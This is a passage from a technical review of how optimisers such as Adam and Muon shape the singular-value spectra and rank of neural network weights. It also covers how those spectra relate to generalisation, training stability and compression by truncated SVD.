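
Adam's effective rank did not simply fall with the learning rate. For the Indian Pines image, in the setting with fewer observed entries, it exceeded gradient descent's by 6.9 at η = 0.003, 0.1 at 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 at 10⁻⁷. A sweep of only the upper part of this range would give the opposite answer about the effect of η from a sweep of only the lower part.

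At the smallest learning rate in the comparison across all four images, Adam's final rank was 0.8 to 7.6 higher than gradient descent's on three images and 1.2 to 2.3 lower on the fourth. With the best learning rate for each optimiser, Adam's error in predicting the missing entries was 11% lower than gradient descent's in one case and 8% higher in another.

### Attention layers and LoRA

Attention has the same symmetry because a head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started with the same predictions, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. With SGD or scalar-Adam, the two models kept making the same predictions up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their query–key products differed by 56% at the end of training.

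Singh then measured the effective rank of the change in each head's query–key product during training. It averaged 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. The optimizers rank in the same order as in the sensing experiment, but the gap is smaller. All the models reached about the same accuracy on unseen sums. Singh used standard default learning rates and did not search for better ones.

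Muon's figure was 17.8 after the same 1,500 steps, but it fell to 14.3 when Singh trained the Muon model further to compare the models at equal training loss. Adam's stayed at about 17. Comparing them only after equal numbers of steps would make Muon and Adam appear to have the same bias.

LoRA fine-tunes a frozen model by adding a low-rank product BA to a weight matrix, and here too a rotation between B and A leaves the product unchanged. After one step of Adam, copies that differed only by such a rotation had products 79% apart. On a text task, the products were 28% apart at the end of training, although the losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.001. LoRA fixes the maximum rank in advance (8 in these runs), so the results show that rotation changes the solution Adam finds, but not that Adam finds solutions of higher rank.

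### The case that Adam does recover low rank

*Pre-Normalization Momentum Governs Optimizer-Induced Rank Bias* (Ravi and Sridhar, ICML 2026) reported almost the opposite result. In deep matrix factorisation, Ravi and Sridhar found that Adam reliably recovers low-rank solutions, while RMSProp ends with far too high a rank. Both optimisers divide each weight's update by the scale of that weight's gradients, but Adam also averages the gradients over time before dividing. Ravi and Sridhar identify this momentum as the cause of the difference.

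They argue that dividing by the gradient scale removes the slow start of weak modes, so noise in directions the target does not need can inflate the small singular values. Adam's averaging reduces that noise. If the noise is independent from step to step, the average M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)g has (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) times the variance of a single gradient. The standard deviation of the noise therefore falls to 23% of its original value at the usual β₁ = 0.9, and to 42% at β₁ = 0.7.

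Experiments support a role for momentum. Adam's low-rank recovery failed when its gradient averaging was removed, and recovery was stable only for β₁ above about 0.7. Averaging after Adam's division step, instead of before it, did not restore recovery.

The variance formula cannot explain that last result. If the divisor changes little over ten or twenty steps, averaging before dividing gives nearly the same update as averaging after dividing. The order can matter only when the divisor changes quickly, for example when a mode starts to grow. Averaging also makes neighbouring steps similar, so over hundreds of steps the noise moves the weights about as far as it would without averaging.

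Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, prove an advantage for reversing Adam's order of operations. Their optimiser divides by an estimate of the gradient's uncertainty before averaging, which lowers the variance of each step given the past. Adam's order is therefore not the only one that can reduce the noise per step.

Ravi and Sridhar also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, and found that RMSProp's updates were larger than AdamW's by nearly the predicted factor (4.4 at β₁ = 0.9). This confirms the step-size calculation but does not show that the model's weights had lower rank.

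Several obvious differences do not explain why these findings disagree with Singh's. Singh ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9, well above the threshold, and its recovery error barely changed with the learning rate or the starting scale. The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Adam's solution had an effective rank of 14 for a target of rank 3. RMSProp was no worse than Adam on the 40 × 40 problem, and neither was consistently better on the larger ones.

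Three other differences could matter. Singh's sensing model had two factors. In a deeper model, the gradient of a weak mode is even smaller, so the division amplifies noise more and leaves more for averaging to correct. The number of measurements could also matter, because with enough of them the low-rank target becomes the only solution and any optimiser that converges will find it. Finally, the two studies use different baselines, and Adam can recover a much lower rank than RMSProp without matching gradient descent. A sweep over β₁ and depth on the same sensing problem, with gradient descent included, would separate these possibilities.

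Older comparisons do not settle the question. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that adaptive optimisers can find solutions that generalise worse than those of gradient descent, but they did not study rank. *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (2023) compared Adam with gradient descent in matrix completion at several depths, and added a penalty that favours low rank. With that penalty, Adam recovered the exact rank of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10, even when the model was a single unfactorised matrix. The low-rank bias in that case came from the penalty, since an unfactorised model has no depth to produce one.

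Adam does not always do better than SGD when depth is combined with noise. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studied deep matrix factorisation with label noise. SGD with label noise tends to lower the trace of the Hessian, and Gatmiry and colleagues linked a low trace to a low nuclear norm. Adam instead lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Adam ended with a larger trace than SGD and recovered the matrix less well. In diagonal linear networks, where the modes coincide with individual weights, Adam's preference for sparse solutions gave it lower test error than SGD.

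## Why does Muon keep the spectrum flatter?

While Adam gives every weight a step of similar size, Muon gives every singular direction of the update a step of the same size. Weak directions therefore grow as fast as strong ones. Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of it.

### Equal steps in every direction

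Muon keeps a running sum of gradients, M ← βM + G, with β often 0.95. If M has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1 and takes a step of size η:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

For the earlier example gradient, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), UVᵀ is the identity, so Muon moves the weights equally far along both singular directions. Gradient descent moves them three times as far along the stronger direction as along the weaker one, and Adam's first step moves them only along the stronger one.

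Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so implementations approximate it. The product MMᵀM equals US³Vᵀ, so a polynomial with only odd powers changes the singular values of M and leaves the singular vectors alone. In the usual version, whose coefficients Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) list in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Muon scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1 and then applies

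f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

five times. A singular value of 0.01 ends at 0.70, one of 0.001 at 0.47 and one of 0.0001 at only 0.05. Practical Muon therefore equalises directions down to roughly a thousandth of the scale of M and still neglects much weaker ones. Practitioners usually train the embeddings and other non-matrix weights with Adam.

### What the learning rate sets

Suppose a single matrix W, starting from zero, has to learn two modes with targets 1 and 0.1, using learning rate η = 0.01 and no momentum or noise. Gradient descent moves each mode in proportion to its remaining error, so the strong mode is always ten times as large as the weak one. Muon adds 0.01 to each mode at every step until that mode reaches its target.

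| Steps | Gradient descent: modes | Effective rank | Muon: modes | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096, 0.010 | 1.36 | 0.10, 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.39, 0.039 | 1.36 | 0.50, 0.10 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.63, 0.063 | 1.36 | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.36 |

Under Muon, each singular value moves by η per step, so a mode needs σ*/η steps to reach its target σ*. Multiplying the loss by 100 would speed up gradient descent a hundredfold but would not change Muon's path.

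The learning rate also limits how precisely Muon can settle. At a constant η = 0.03, the weak mode rises to 0.09 and then alternates between 0.12 and 0.09. A direction absent from the target also oscillates, and its singular value averages η/2 instead of shrinking to zero. Suppose W has 98 such directions besides the two modes. With η = 0.03, their average size of 0.015 raises the effective rank to about 31, while the stable rank stays at 1.03. With η = 0.003, the effective rank is about 3.2. In this example, a larger learning rate makes the spectrum flatter, and lowering η late in training removes most of the effect.

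Mini-batch noise also helps keep the spectrum flatter, because Muon takes equally large steps in directions that contain only noise and in directions that contain signal. Over T steps, updates in a consistent direction add up to ηT. If the noise were independent from step to step, its sum in a square matrix would have a largest singular value of about 2η√T. After 10,000 steps, the total would be 10,000η for the consistent direction and about 200η for the noise. Momentum makes successive updates similar, which raises the noise total.

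Noise can also rotate the update. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) derive that, for a square gradient, the sensitivity of the update UVᵀ to noise grows with the sum of 1/(σ_i + σ_j)² over pairs of the gradient's singular values. Two singular values of 0.01 contribute 10,000 times as much to this sum as two singular values of 1.

### Equal growth in a product of matrices

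Muon updates each weight matrix separately, so it is less obvious that the singular values of a product of two matrices should grow equally. Under the assumptions of the mode equation they do, because both factors gain strength at the same constant speed. In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the factors start aligned with the target. They proved that with the usual LoRA start, where one factor is zero and the other is small and random, the singular values of the product still grow at nearly equal rates if the start is small enough. The proof covers a smoothed, continuous version of Muon without momentum.

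One numerical test used a 60 × 70 target matrix with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7, and a learning rate η of 0.01. Under Muon, the five modes rose together and the smallest reached its target first. If a mode grows by η per step in both factors, it needs about √σ*/η steps to reach its target singular value σ*, which gives 84 steps for the weakest mode and 283 for the strongest. Gradient descent learned the strongest mode first.

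Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa-Base and LLaMA-3.2-1B, with LoRA products of rank 8. Under Muon, the eight singular values of each product rose almost in parallel, and the effective rank stayed close to 8 in every layer. Under AdamW, a few singular values often grew faster than the rest, though not in every matrix. These products start at zero, so their spectra contain only what training added.

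### Weight decay caps the largest singular value

With decoupled weight decay, each step of Muon multiplies W by 1 − ηλ and then adds a matrix whose largest singular value is η. The largest singular value of W can therefore grow only while it is below 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay is a method for minimising the loss subject to this limit. If the loss would keep falling as several singular values grew past the limit, they all end at 1/λ, so the top of the spectrum is flat.

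Their experiments confirmed the cap. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 2, singular values that started above 0.5 dropped below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The cap also held in larger image and language models at λ = 2 and λ = 4. These values of λ are very high, however. At λ = 0.01 the cap is 100, which most layers are unlikely to reach, so the cap cannot explain flat spectra under ordinary weight decay.

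Chen and colleagues also compared the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA model after training with each optimiser. Muon kept the singular values in a regular, contained distribution, while AdamW did not. The comparison uses histograms and no rank measures, so it does not show how much of the difference is in scale and how much is in shape.

### Spectra of language models under Muon and Adam

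In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model with each optimiser and compared the matrices that researchers regard as the model's store of facts: the value and output matrices of the attention layers, and the feed-forward layers. Over ten random seeds, Muon gave these matrices a higher effective rank than Adam, and their ten largest singular values held a smaller share of the total squared strength. The gap appeared at the start of training. Muon's spectra hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's fluctuated during training and depended strongly on the seed.

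Their explanation starts with a simple memory, a matrix that sums one rank-one piece per fact. If the pieces are perpendicular, the gradient's singular values at the start are roughly proportional to how often each fact appears in the data. If 20% of the facts account for 80% of the examples, each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. Gradient descent initially learns the common fact 16 times as fast, whereas Muon learns both at nearly the same rate. Wang and colleagues proved this for a one-layer model. In the same model, Adam's result depends on the coordinates that represent the facts. Some choices give a balanced result, but with others the smallest singular value of Adam's first update is at most a quarter of the largest.

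The same pattern appeared in a question-answering task with more than 200,000 invented biographies, some far more frequent than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all learned the common biographies almost perfectly, but Muon learned the rare ones much better than Adam did.

Wang and colleagues also switched individual parts of the language model from Adam to Muon:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
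|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All | 3.565 |

Muon also flattened the query and key matrices, but switching those two to Muon gave only about 9% of the full improvement. A flatter spectrum therefore does not help every layer equally.

Qu and colleagues found a similar difference in a 561-million-parameter model trained on about 11 billion tokens. They set η to 0.02 for Muon and 0.001 for Adam so that the two models reached similar scores (0.21 and 0.19) on a general benchmark. Throughout training, the query, key and value matrices had clearly higher stable rank under Muon, as did the feed-forward layers. When they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with rank-8 LoRA, the factors had stable ranks of about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam.

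Beneventano and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps with Muon and with AdamW. Across the attention layers, the entropy of the scaled singular values averaged 0.38 higher under Muon, which corresponds to an effective rank about 1.5 times as high. The attention input projection had a nuclear norm of 656 and a rank measure, (Σσ_i)²/Σσ_i², of 58 under Muon, compared with 386 and 22 under AdamW. These figures imply Frobenius norms of about 86 and 82, so the two matrices have almost the same scale and differ mainly in how their singular values are distributed.

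This comparison has weaknesses. Each optimiser ran with a single seed, and both used η = 0.0006, which does not make their steps the same size. In a 768 × 768 matrix, an Adam step that changes every entry by η has a Frobenius norm of 768η, while an unscaled Muon step has one of about 28η. Many implementations multiply Muon's step by a factor that depends on the matrix size, so the same η can give different step sizes in different codebases. Another weakness is that an AI system wrote all but one section of the paper.

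### Muon does not always flatten

Many solutions may remain once a model fits its data, and Beneventano and colleagues asked which of them Muon favours. They studied linear regression with fewer measurements than unknowns. Their model of Muon replaces the gradient's singular directions with those of W itself and removes any part of the update that would worsen the fit. Each singular value then shrinks at a rate ηα_i. The factor α_i is between 0 and 1 and measures how far that singular value's input direction lies outside the directions that the measurements cover.

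Whether the spectrum flattens depends on which directions the data don't constrain. If only the strongest directions are unconstrained, only they shrink, and the spectrum flattens. If all directions are equally unconstrained, they all shrink by the same amount, and the spectrum becomes more concentrated. For example, when singular values of 3, 1 and 1 each lose 0.5, they become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank falls from 2.6 to 2.2.

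This flow has a low-rank bias, although the paper presents it as evidence against one. For a full-rank W, the matrix UVᵀ from W's singular value decomposition is the gradient of the nuclear norm, so the flow lowers the nuclear norm as fast as it can while keeping the fit. On ten small matrix-sensing problems, however, Muon itself reached solutions with nuclear norms 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible (1.59 on average) and much flatter spectra than the minimum-norm solutions. The flow is therefore a poor guide to Muon's final spectrum. The paper reports that gradient and weight directions nearly matched in these runs, but the figure meant to show this is a placeholder.

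Those experiments trained a single unfactorised matrix, and gradient descent has no low-rank bias in that setting either. In Singh's comparison, Muon recovered a rank-3 matrix almost exactly when it trained two factors on enough measurements. Muon can therefore learn a low-rank matrix when the data require one.

### Language against vision

Beneventano and colleagues also trained a small language model on Shakespeare and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using three runs per optimiser. With AdamW, the stable rank collapsed on the language task but not on the image task. Muon preserved it on both. Muon gave the better validation loss on language, and AdamW did better on images.

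They suggest that equal updates help when a task needs many directions and can be useless or harmful when it needs few. The experiment is consistent with that idea but does not test it, because the two tasks also differ in data, architecture and loss. AdamW also performed better where its rank had not collapsed, so preserving rank may matter only where Adam would lose it.

### Fractional powers between Muon and gradient descent

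A milder version of Muon keeps part of the information in the gradient's singular values. Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, use the update US^pVᵀ with p between 0 and 1, so that p = 0 is Muon and p = 1 is gradient descent. With p = 1/3, a direction 16 times as strong as another in the gradient gets a step only 2.5 times as large. The computation again needs no decomposition. Starting from G_0 = G, it repeats

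G_{n+1} = G_n + c(G − G_nG_nᵀG_n),

which stops changing when each singular value has become the cube root of its original value. They found that a constant c close to 2/3 converges quickly.

The exponent sets how strongly a product of two matrices favours large modes. Under the assumptions of the mode equation, the strength a of a mode starts to grow according to da/dt = (aσ*)^p. From a vanishingly small start, the mode's singular value in the product is then proportional to σ* raised to the power 2p/(1 − p). For targets of 1 and 0.1, the early growth gives:

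| p | Weak mode as a fraction of the strong one |
|---|---|
| 0 (Muon) | 1 |
| 1/5 | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 1 (gradient descent) | Approaches 0 as the start shrinks |

At p = 1/3, the growing product already has the shape of its target. Larger exponents bring back the strongest-first order.

Dong and Sawin found that, in training from scratch, the average effective rank fell sharply with the fractional version (p = 1/3), especially early on, and only slowly with Muon. But the fractional version had the worse loss. An exact decomposition gave the same ordering, so the approximation did not cause the difference.

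Fine-tuning reversed the result. Dong and Sawin fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The model solved 48.3% with the fractional version, 46.4% with AdamW and 41.8% with Muon. Qu and colleagues had found that models fine-tune slightly better with the optimiser used to pretrain them, which could explain Muon's poor result on a model pretrained with AdamW. Dong and Sawin therefore pretrained a model with Muon and fine-tuned it on the same problems. It solved 12.9% with the fractional version, 11.4% with AdamW and 8.1% with Muon.

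They argue that a model has to learn many directions in pretraining but needs to change only a few in fine-tuning, and that the gradient's singular values identify those few. The rank measurements do not test this, because they come from training from scratch, where the lower-rank model did worse.

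## Does a low-rank spectrum go with better generalisation?

Language models trained with Muon had flatter spectra and lower validation losses than those trained with Adam, whereas ResNet-18 classified new images better when smaller batches lowered its rank. Both results make sense if the best rank depends on how many directions a task needs and how accurately the training data determine them.

### How a low rank can lower the test error

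An n × m matrix of rank r has r(n + m − r) free parameters. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has 9,975 free parameters and a million entries, so about 1% of the entries could in principle determine the rest. This is why the factorised models in the matrix-sensing experiments recovered a matrix that gradient descent on the full matrix did not.

A low rank can also filter out noise. Suppose the training data give the correct matrix plus random noise, scaled as in the earlier outlier example so that the noise's singular values lie between 0 and 2. If the correct matrix is 100 × 100 and has a single mode of strength 3, the noisy matrix has a squared error of 100. Its best rank-one approximation has a squared error of only about 2.3, because it discards 99 modes that are almost entirely noise.

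For large matrices, keeping a mode with true singular value x leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/x², and dropping it leaves x². These errors are equal at x = √3 ≈ 1.73, a cutoff that Gavish and Donoho derived in 2014. A mode with true singular value 1.5 appears as an outlier at 2.17, but dropping it still gives a more accurate matrix.

The cutoff falls as the data grow. Averaging over N examples makes the noise proportional to 1/√N, so with a hundred times as many examples, modes a tenth as strong become worth keeping. If the target has σ_i = 1/i and the noise initially reaches 0.2, the best rank rises from about 5 to about 57. This calculation covers a single matrix, but it gives a reason to expect low rank to help most when data are scarce or noisy.

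### A bound that contains the stable rank

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved a guarantee for whole networks in 2017. It covers ReLU networks with L layers of at most h units, trained on N examples. Apart from a constant factor and a small extra term, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

(c/γ) √( L² h ln(Lh) · (s_1 s_2 ... s_L)² · (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_L) / N ).

Here s_l is the largest singular value of layer l, r_l is its stable rank and c is the length of the longest input. A training example counts as correct only if the score of the right class exceeds every other score by the margin γ.

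In practice the bound is far too large to be useful. For five layers of 500 units, 50,000 examples and c = γ, it gives 9.9 when each layer has a stable rank of 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. This generously assumes a largest singular value of 1 in every layer. With a stable rank of 1 the bound is still 3.1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million examples.

A falling stable rank does not always tighten the bound either. If a layer's Frobenius norm f stays fixed, then s² = f²/r, so the largest singular value grows as the stable rank falls. In a five-layer network, halving every stable rank in this way makes the bound four times larger. Lowering the stable rank tightens the bound only if the weaker singular values shrink while the largest stays fixed.

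### Rank and generalisation in trained networks

David Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracks singular values in an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The settings came mostly from earlier work, so they resemble normal practice. The effective rank of nearly all the weight matrices fell during training.

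Yunis uses the entropy, without the exponential, as the effective rank and divides it by the full rank of the matrix. A flat spectrum then scores 0.065 in a layer of width 64 but 0.012 in a layer of width 512. The measure therefore works for following one layer over time or across settings, but not for comparing layers of different sizes.

In the weight-decay sweep, the coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16, which used SGD with momentum, and from 0 to 10 for the other networks, which used AdamW. Moderate decay sometimes gave better validation results than none, and networks with very strong decay could still generalise at a much lower rank. Performance collapsed when the rank became too low, and the level of decay at which this happened depended on the task.

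Yunis concludes that lower rank goes with better generalisation and a smaller gap between training and validation loss, but only "to a very rough degree", and reports no correlation coefficient. The gap can also shrink without any improvement on new data. For example, if stronger decay raises the training loss from 0.1 to 0.5 while the validation loss stays at 0.6, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

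Comparing true with random labels gives a sharper contrast in generalisation, because a network can memorise random labels but they have no pattern that carries over to new images. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using a constant learning rate. Both networks reached zero training error, but the middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. With true labels, the singular directions of neighbouring middle layers also stayed aligned, whereas with random labels they aligned and then drifted apart. VGG-16 and the speech model gave similar but weaker results, although the speech model never fully fitted the random labels.

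This comparison holds the architecture, the optimiser and the final training error fixed, so the spectrum contains information about generalisation that the training error lacks. But the labels determine both the rank and the test accuracy, so the experiment does not show that lowering a network's rank would make it generalise better.

Yunis found the same association over time in grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later, often suddenly, starts to generalise. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition and a 12-layer network learning handwritten digits, the validation loss dropped as the effective rank of the weights fell. Without weight decay, neither change happened when the transformer was trained on 30% of the possible sums, but with 90% it learned a low-rank solution and generalised.

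### Predicting test accuracy from the weights alone

If spectra carry information about generalisation, one might be able to judge a network without test data. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, proposed doing this using the heavy tails of the layers' spectra. For each layer, they compute the eigenvalues λ = σ²/n of WᵀW/n and fit a power law to the largest ones, so that their density falls as λ^(−α). The exponent α is 1 plus the inverse of the average of ln(λ/λ_min), where the fitted tail begins at λ_min.

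A smaller exponent means a heavier tail and a lower rank. If all 100 singular values of a matrix followed the power law exactly, the k-th would be proportional to k^(−1/(2(α−1))):

| Exponent α | k-th singular value | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/k | 1.6 | 40 |
| 2 | 1/k^(1/2) | 5.2 | 84 |
| 4 | 1/k^(1/6) | 31 | 99 |

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that exponents between 2 and 4 indicate a well-regularised layer. Values below 2 suggest overfitting and rank collapse, and values above 4 suggest a layer that training has barely changed. By this rule, moderate spectral decay is a better sign than the lowest possible rank.

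Martin and Mahoney found that their measure correlated well with the published test accuracies of pretrained image classifiers within families such as VGG and ResNet. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) extended the approach to language models, using an exponent averaged over layers.

The power-law fits are a weak point. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) notes that tests need an exceptionally large sample to reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution. Thamm and colleagues accepted a power law for only one of the dense layers in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG19. The exponent is also imprecise for small layers. By the standard formula for independent samples, an exponent of 3 fitted to 20 eigenvalues has a standard error of 0.45.

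An exponent can still usefully summarise spectral decay if the tail is not a power law, so the more serious objections concern whether it predicts generalisation. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared language models that use ordinary normalisation layers with models that instead limit the size of activations with a tanh function. At the largest of five sizes, 92.2% of the tanh model's layers had exponents in the power-law range, against 63.6% of the ordinary model's, but the tanh model's validation loss was 27.9% worse. The two models differ in architecture, and the study counted every exponent below 6 as healthy, so this is a counterexample only to a loose version of the rule.

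Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a group that includes Mahoney, accept that the earlier measures lack a rigorous statistical justification. They derive a replacement from Bayesian model comparison, using only the final layer. With its free constant set to the best value for each model, the measure is a constant plus

½ ln(arithmetic mean of σ_i² / geometric mean of σ_i²).

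A lower value of the measure should mean a better model. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the language-model results could be due to chance. The measure did not predict accuracy for vision transformers or for networks with dropout (random removal of units during training) before the final layer.

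The new measure is also smallest for flat spectra, because the two means are equal only if all singular values are equal. It exceeds its minimum by 1.58, 0.34 and 0.03 for the three spectra in the table, so the spectrum with the highest rank scores best. A correlation between this measure and accuracy is therefore evidence against a simple preference for low rank, at least in the final layer.

Wilson and colleagues also followed the measure during the training of a ResNet-50. It tracked the test loss closely only when they set the constant using the epoch with the lowest test error. When they reset the constant from the weights at every epoch, the correlation was poor. Without test data, they could not have used the measure to decide when to stop training.

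### Is an exponent of 2 special?

*SETOL* proposes a theory in which a layer's contribution to test accuracy depends only on its spectrum, with α = 2 as the boundary between the best generalisation and overfitting. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, argues that at α = 2 the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 have the same sum as those between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. When α is below 2, the largest eigenvalues dominate the sum, so it may vary a lot between training runs.

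This identifies a special point in the spectrum but does not prove that accuracy peaks there. Martin's measurements are mixed. In a small digit classifier trained by SGD at η = 0.32, the first layer's exponents averaged 2.00 over five runs, but the top quarter of the tail's range (on a logarithmic scale) contributed more than twice as much to the sum as any other quarter.

In a much longer run, a digit classifier reached perfect training accuracy after about 100,000 steps and its best test accuracy after about a million, when the exponents were near 2. Test accuracy then dropped sharply, and the exponents fell below 2 only after the drop had begun. But as soon as accuracy started to fall, the spectrum developed outliers that remained after Martin shuffled all the weights within each matrix. Shuffling destroys learned structure, so these outliers indicate that a few individual weights had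 become very large.

Martin also trained the same type of network with AdamW and Muon. After 20 epochs the two networks had similar accuracy, but the first layer's exponent was below 2 under AdamW and about 4 under Muon. By the rule of thumb, the AdamW layer is overfitted and the Muon layer is barely well regularised. This comparison is not quite fair, because Martin used a different fitting procedure for each optimiser. After 500 epochs Muon's exponents had approached 2, and its test accuracy had not fallen.

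### When a low rank hurts

A low-rank matrix cannot fit a target that needs many directions. If the target has 100 equal singular values, the best rank-ten approximation misses 90% of its squared Frobenius norm, however much data there is. Language models may face this problem with rare facts, since each one can need its own direction. This would be consistent with Muon's advantage over Adam on rare biographies. Yunis suggests that language modelling may require a higher rank than sorting images into ten classes, because a model has to memorise rare words.

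A falling rank can also precede a breakdown in training. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied a 5-million-parameter language model trained at a moderate learning rate. Around step 20,000, the stable rank of the weights in the early layers dropped sharply, and the gradient norm then began to grow explosively. At the same time, each layer's strongest output direction became more closely aligned with the next layer's strongest input direction.

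They proved that these two changes together can cause the explosion. Let M be the smallest factor by which any layer stretches its strongest direction, and let a be the alignment between neighbouring layers, from 0 to 1. A change in the input of an L-layer network can grow by a factor of at least (aM)^L / a. With 48 layers and a = 0.9, this bound is 0.7 for M = 1.1 and 45 for M = 1.2. For a linear layer with a fixed Frobenius norm, a 16% fall in stable rank raises M from 1.1 to 1.2.

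The proposed remedy, the MSign optimiser, applies Muon's operation to the weights instead of the updates. About every 100 training steps, it makes all the nonzero singular values of each selected weight matrix equal, then rescales the matrix to its previous Frobenius norm. MSign prevented the failure in four language models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, all of which failed without it. Applying it only to the attention layers was enough, but applying it only to the feed-forward layers was not.

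Because MSign keeps the Frobenius norm fixed, it lowers the largest singular value whenever it raises the stable rank. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the spectrum's shape from the effect of the largest singular value's size, and the proof suggests that this size matters. Ren and colleagues describe their mechanism as sufficient for failure but not necessary. A loss explosion also differs from overfitting, because the model stops fitting even its training data.

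### Changing the rank directly

Most of the evidence for a link between rank and generalisation comes from sweeps over settings such as weight decay and batch size. These settings also change the noise, the weight norm and the effective learning rate, any of which could affect test error. The full-batch learning-rate sweeps compared test errors but did not measure rank.

The spectrum of one layer also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the input weights of one hidden unit by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 leaves every prediction, and hence the test error, unchanged. If the first layer is a 512 × 512 identity matrix, this rescaling reduces its stable rank from 512 to 1.05, so the stable rank of a layer cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises.

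Interventions on the spectrum are more informative. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied grokking in one-layer transformers. The entropy of the activations' spectrum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, fell below about 0.61 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before the network generalised. Mixing the activations during training to keep the entropy up delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. When the weight norm was also held to its usual path, the delay was about 8,300 steps.

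Mixing the activations may disturb learning in other ways, and fully connected networks went through the same fall in entropy without generalising. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall is necessary in their setting but not sufficient. Their result concerns activations, but they also describe work by DeMoss and colleagues (2024), who found that penalising the spectral entropy of the weights induced grokking. That is better evidence that lowering the rank can help, although it comes from tasks with an unusually simple underlying rule.

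The gains have not appeared on more ordinary tasks. Martin built an optimiser extension that reshapes the largest eigenvalues after every epoch to push the exponents towards 2. Over five runs of 35 epochs on handwritten digits, the exponents moved as intended, but accuracy was equal to or slightly below that of plain AdamW. This is a weak test because handwritten digits leave little room for improvement. The singular-value penalty of Andriianov and colleagues lowered a language model's rank but slightly raised its validation loss.

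## How far can a network be compressed, given its spectrum?

A lower rank can make a network cheaper to store and run even when it does nothing for test error. The usual method is truncated SVD, which keeps the r largest singular values of a matrix with their singular vectors and sets the rest to zero. No other matrix of rank r is closer to the original, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values:

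‖W − W_r‖² = σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + ...

Balzano and colleagues trace this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. In 1960 Mirsky extended it to every matrix norm that rotations leave unchanged.

### The break-even rank

Truncation can save memory if W_r is stored as an n × r matrix and an r × m matrix, which together hold r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. That is fewer numbers only if r < mn/(m + n). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore takes less memory only below rank 2,048, half its full rank. Rank 1,024 halves the memory, but saving even 10% requires reducing the rank to 1,843, which discards 55% of the singular values. The threshold is a larger fraction of full rank for elongated matrices. A 1,024 × 4,096 matrix takes less memory up to rank 819, which is 80% of its full rank.

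Factorisation can also reduce the memory a language model uses while generating text. The model normally stores the outputs of its key and value matrices for every earlier token. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Swift-SVD* that a factorised layer can instead store the r intermediate numbers for each token. This saves memory whenever r is smaller than the layer's output dimension, even if r is above the break-even rank for the weights.

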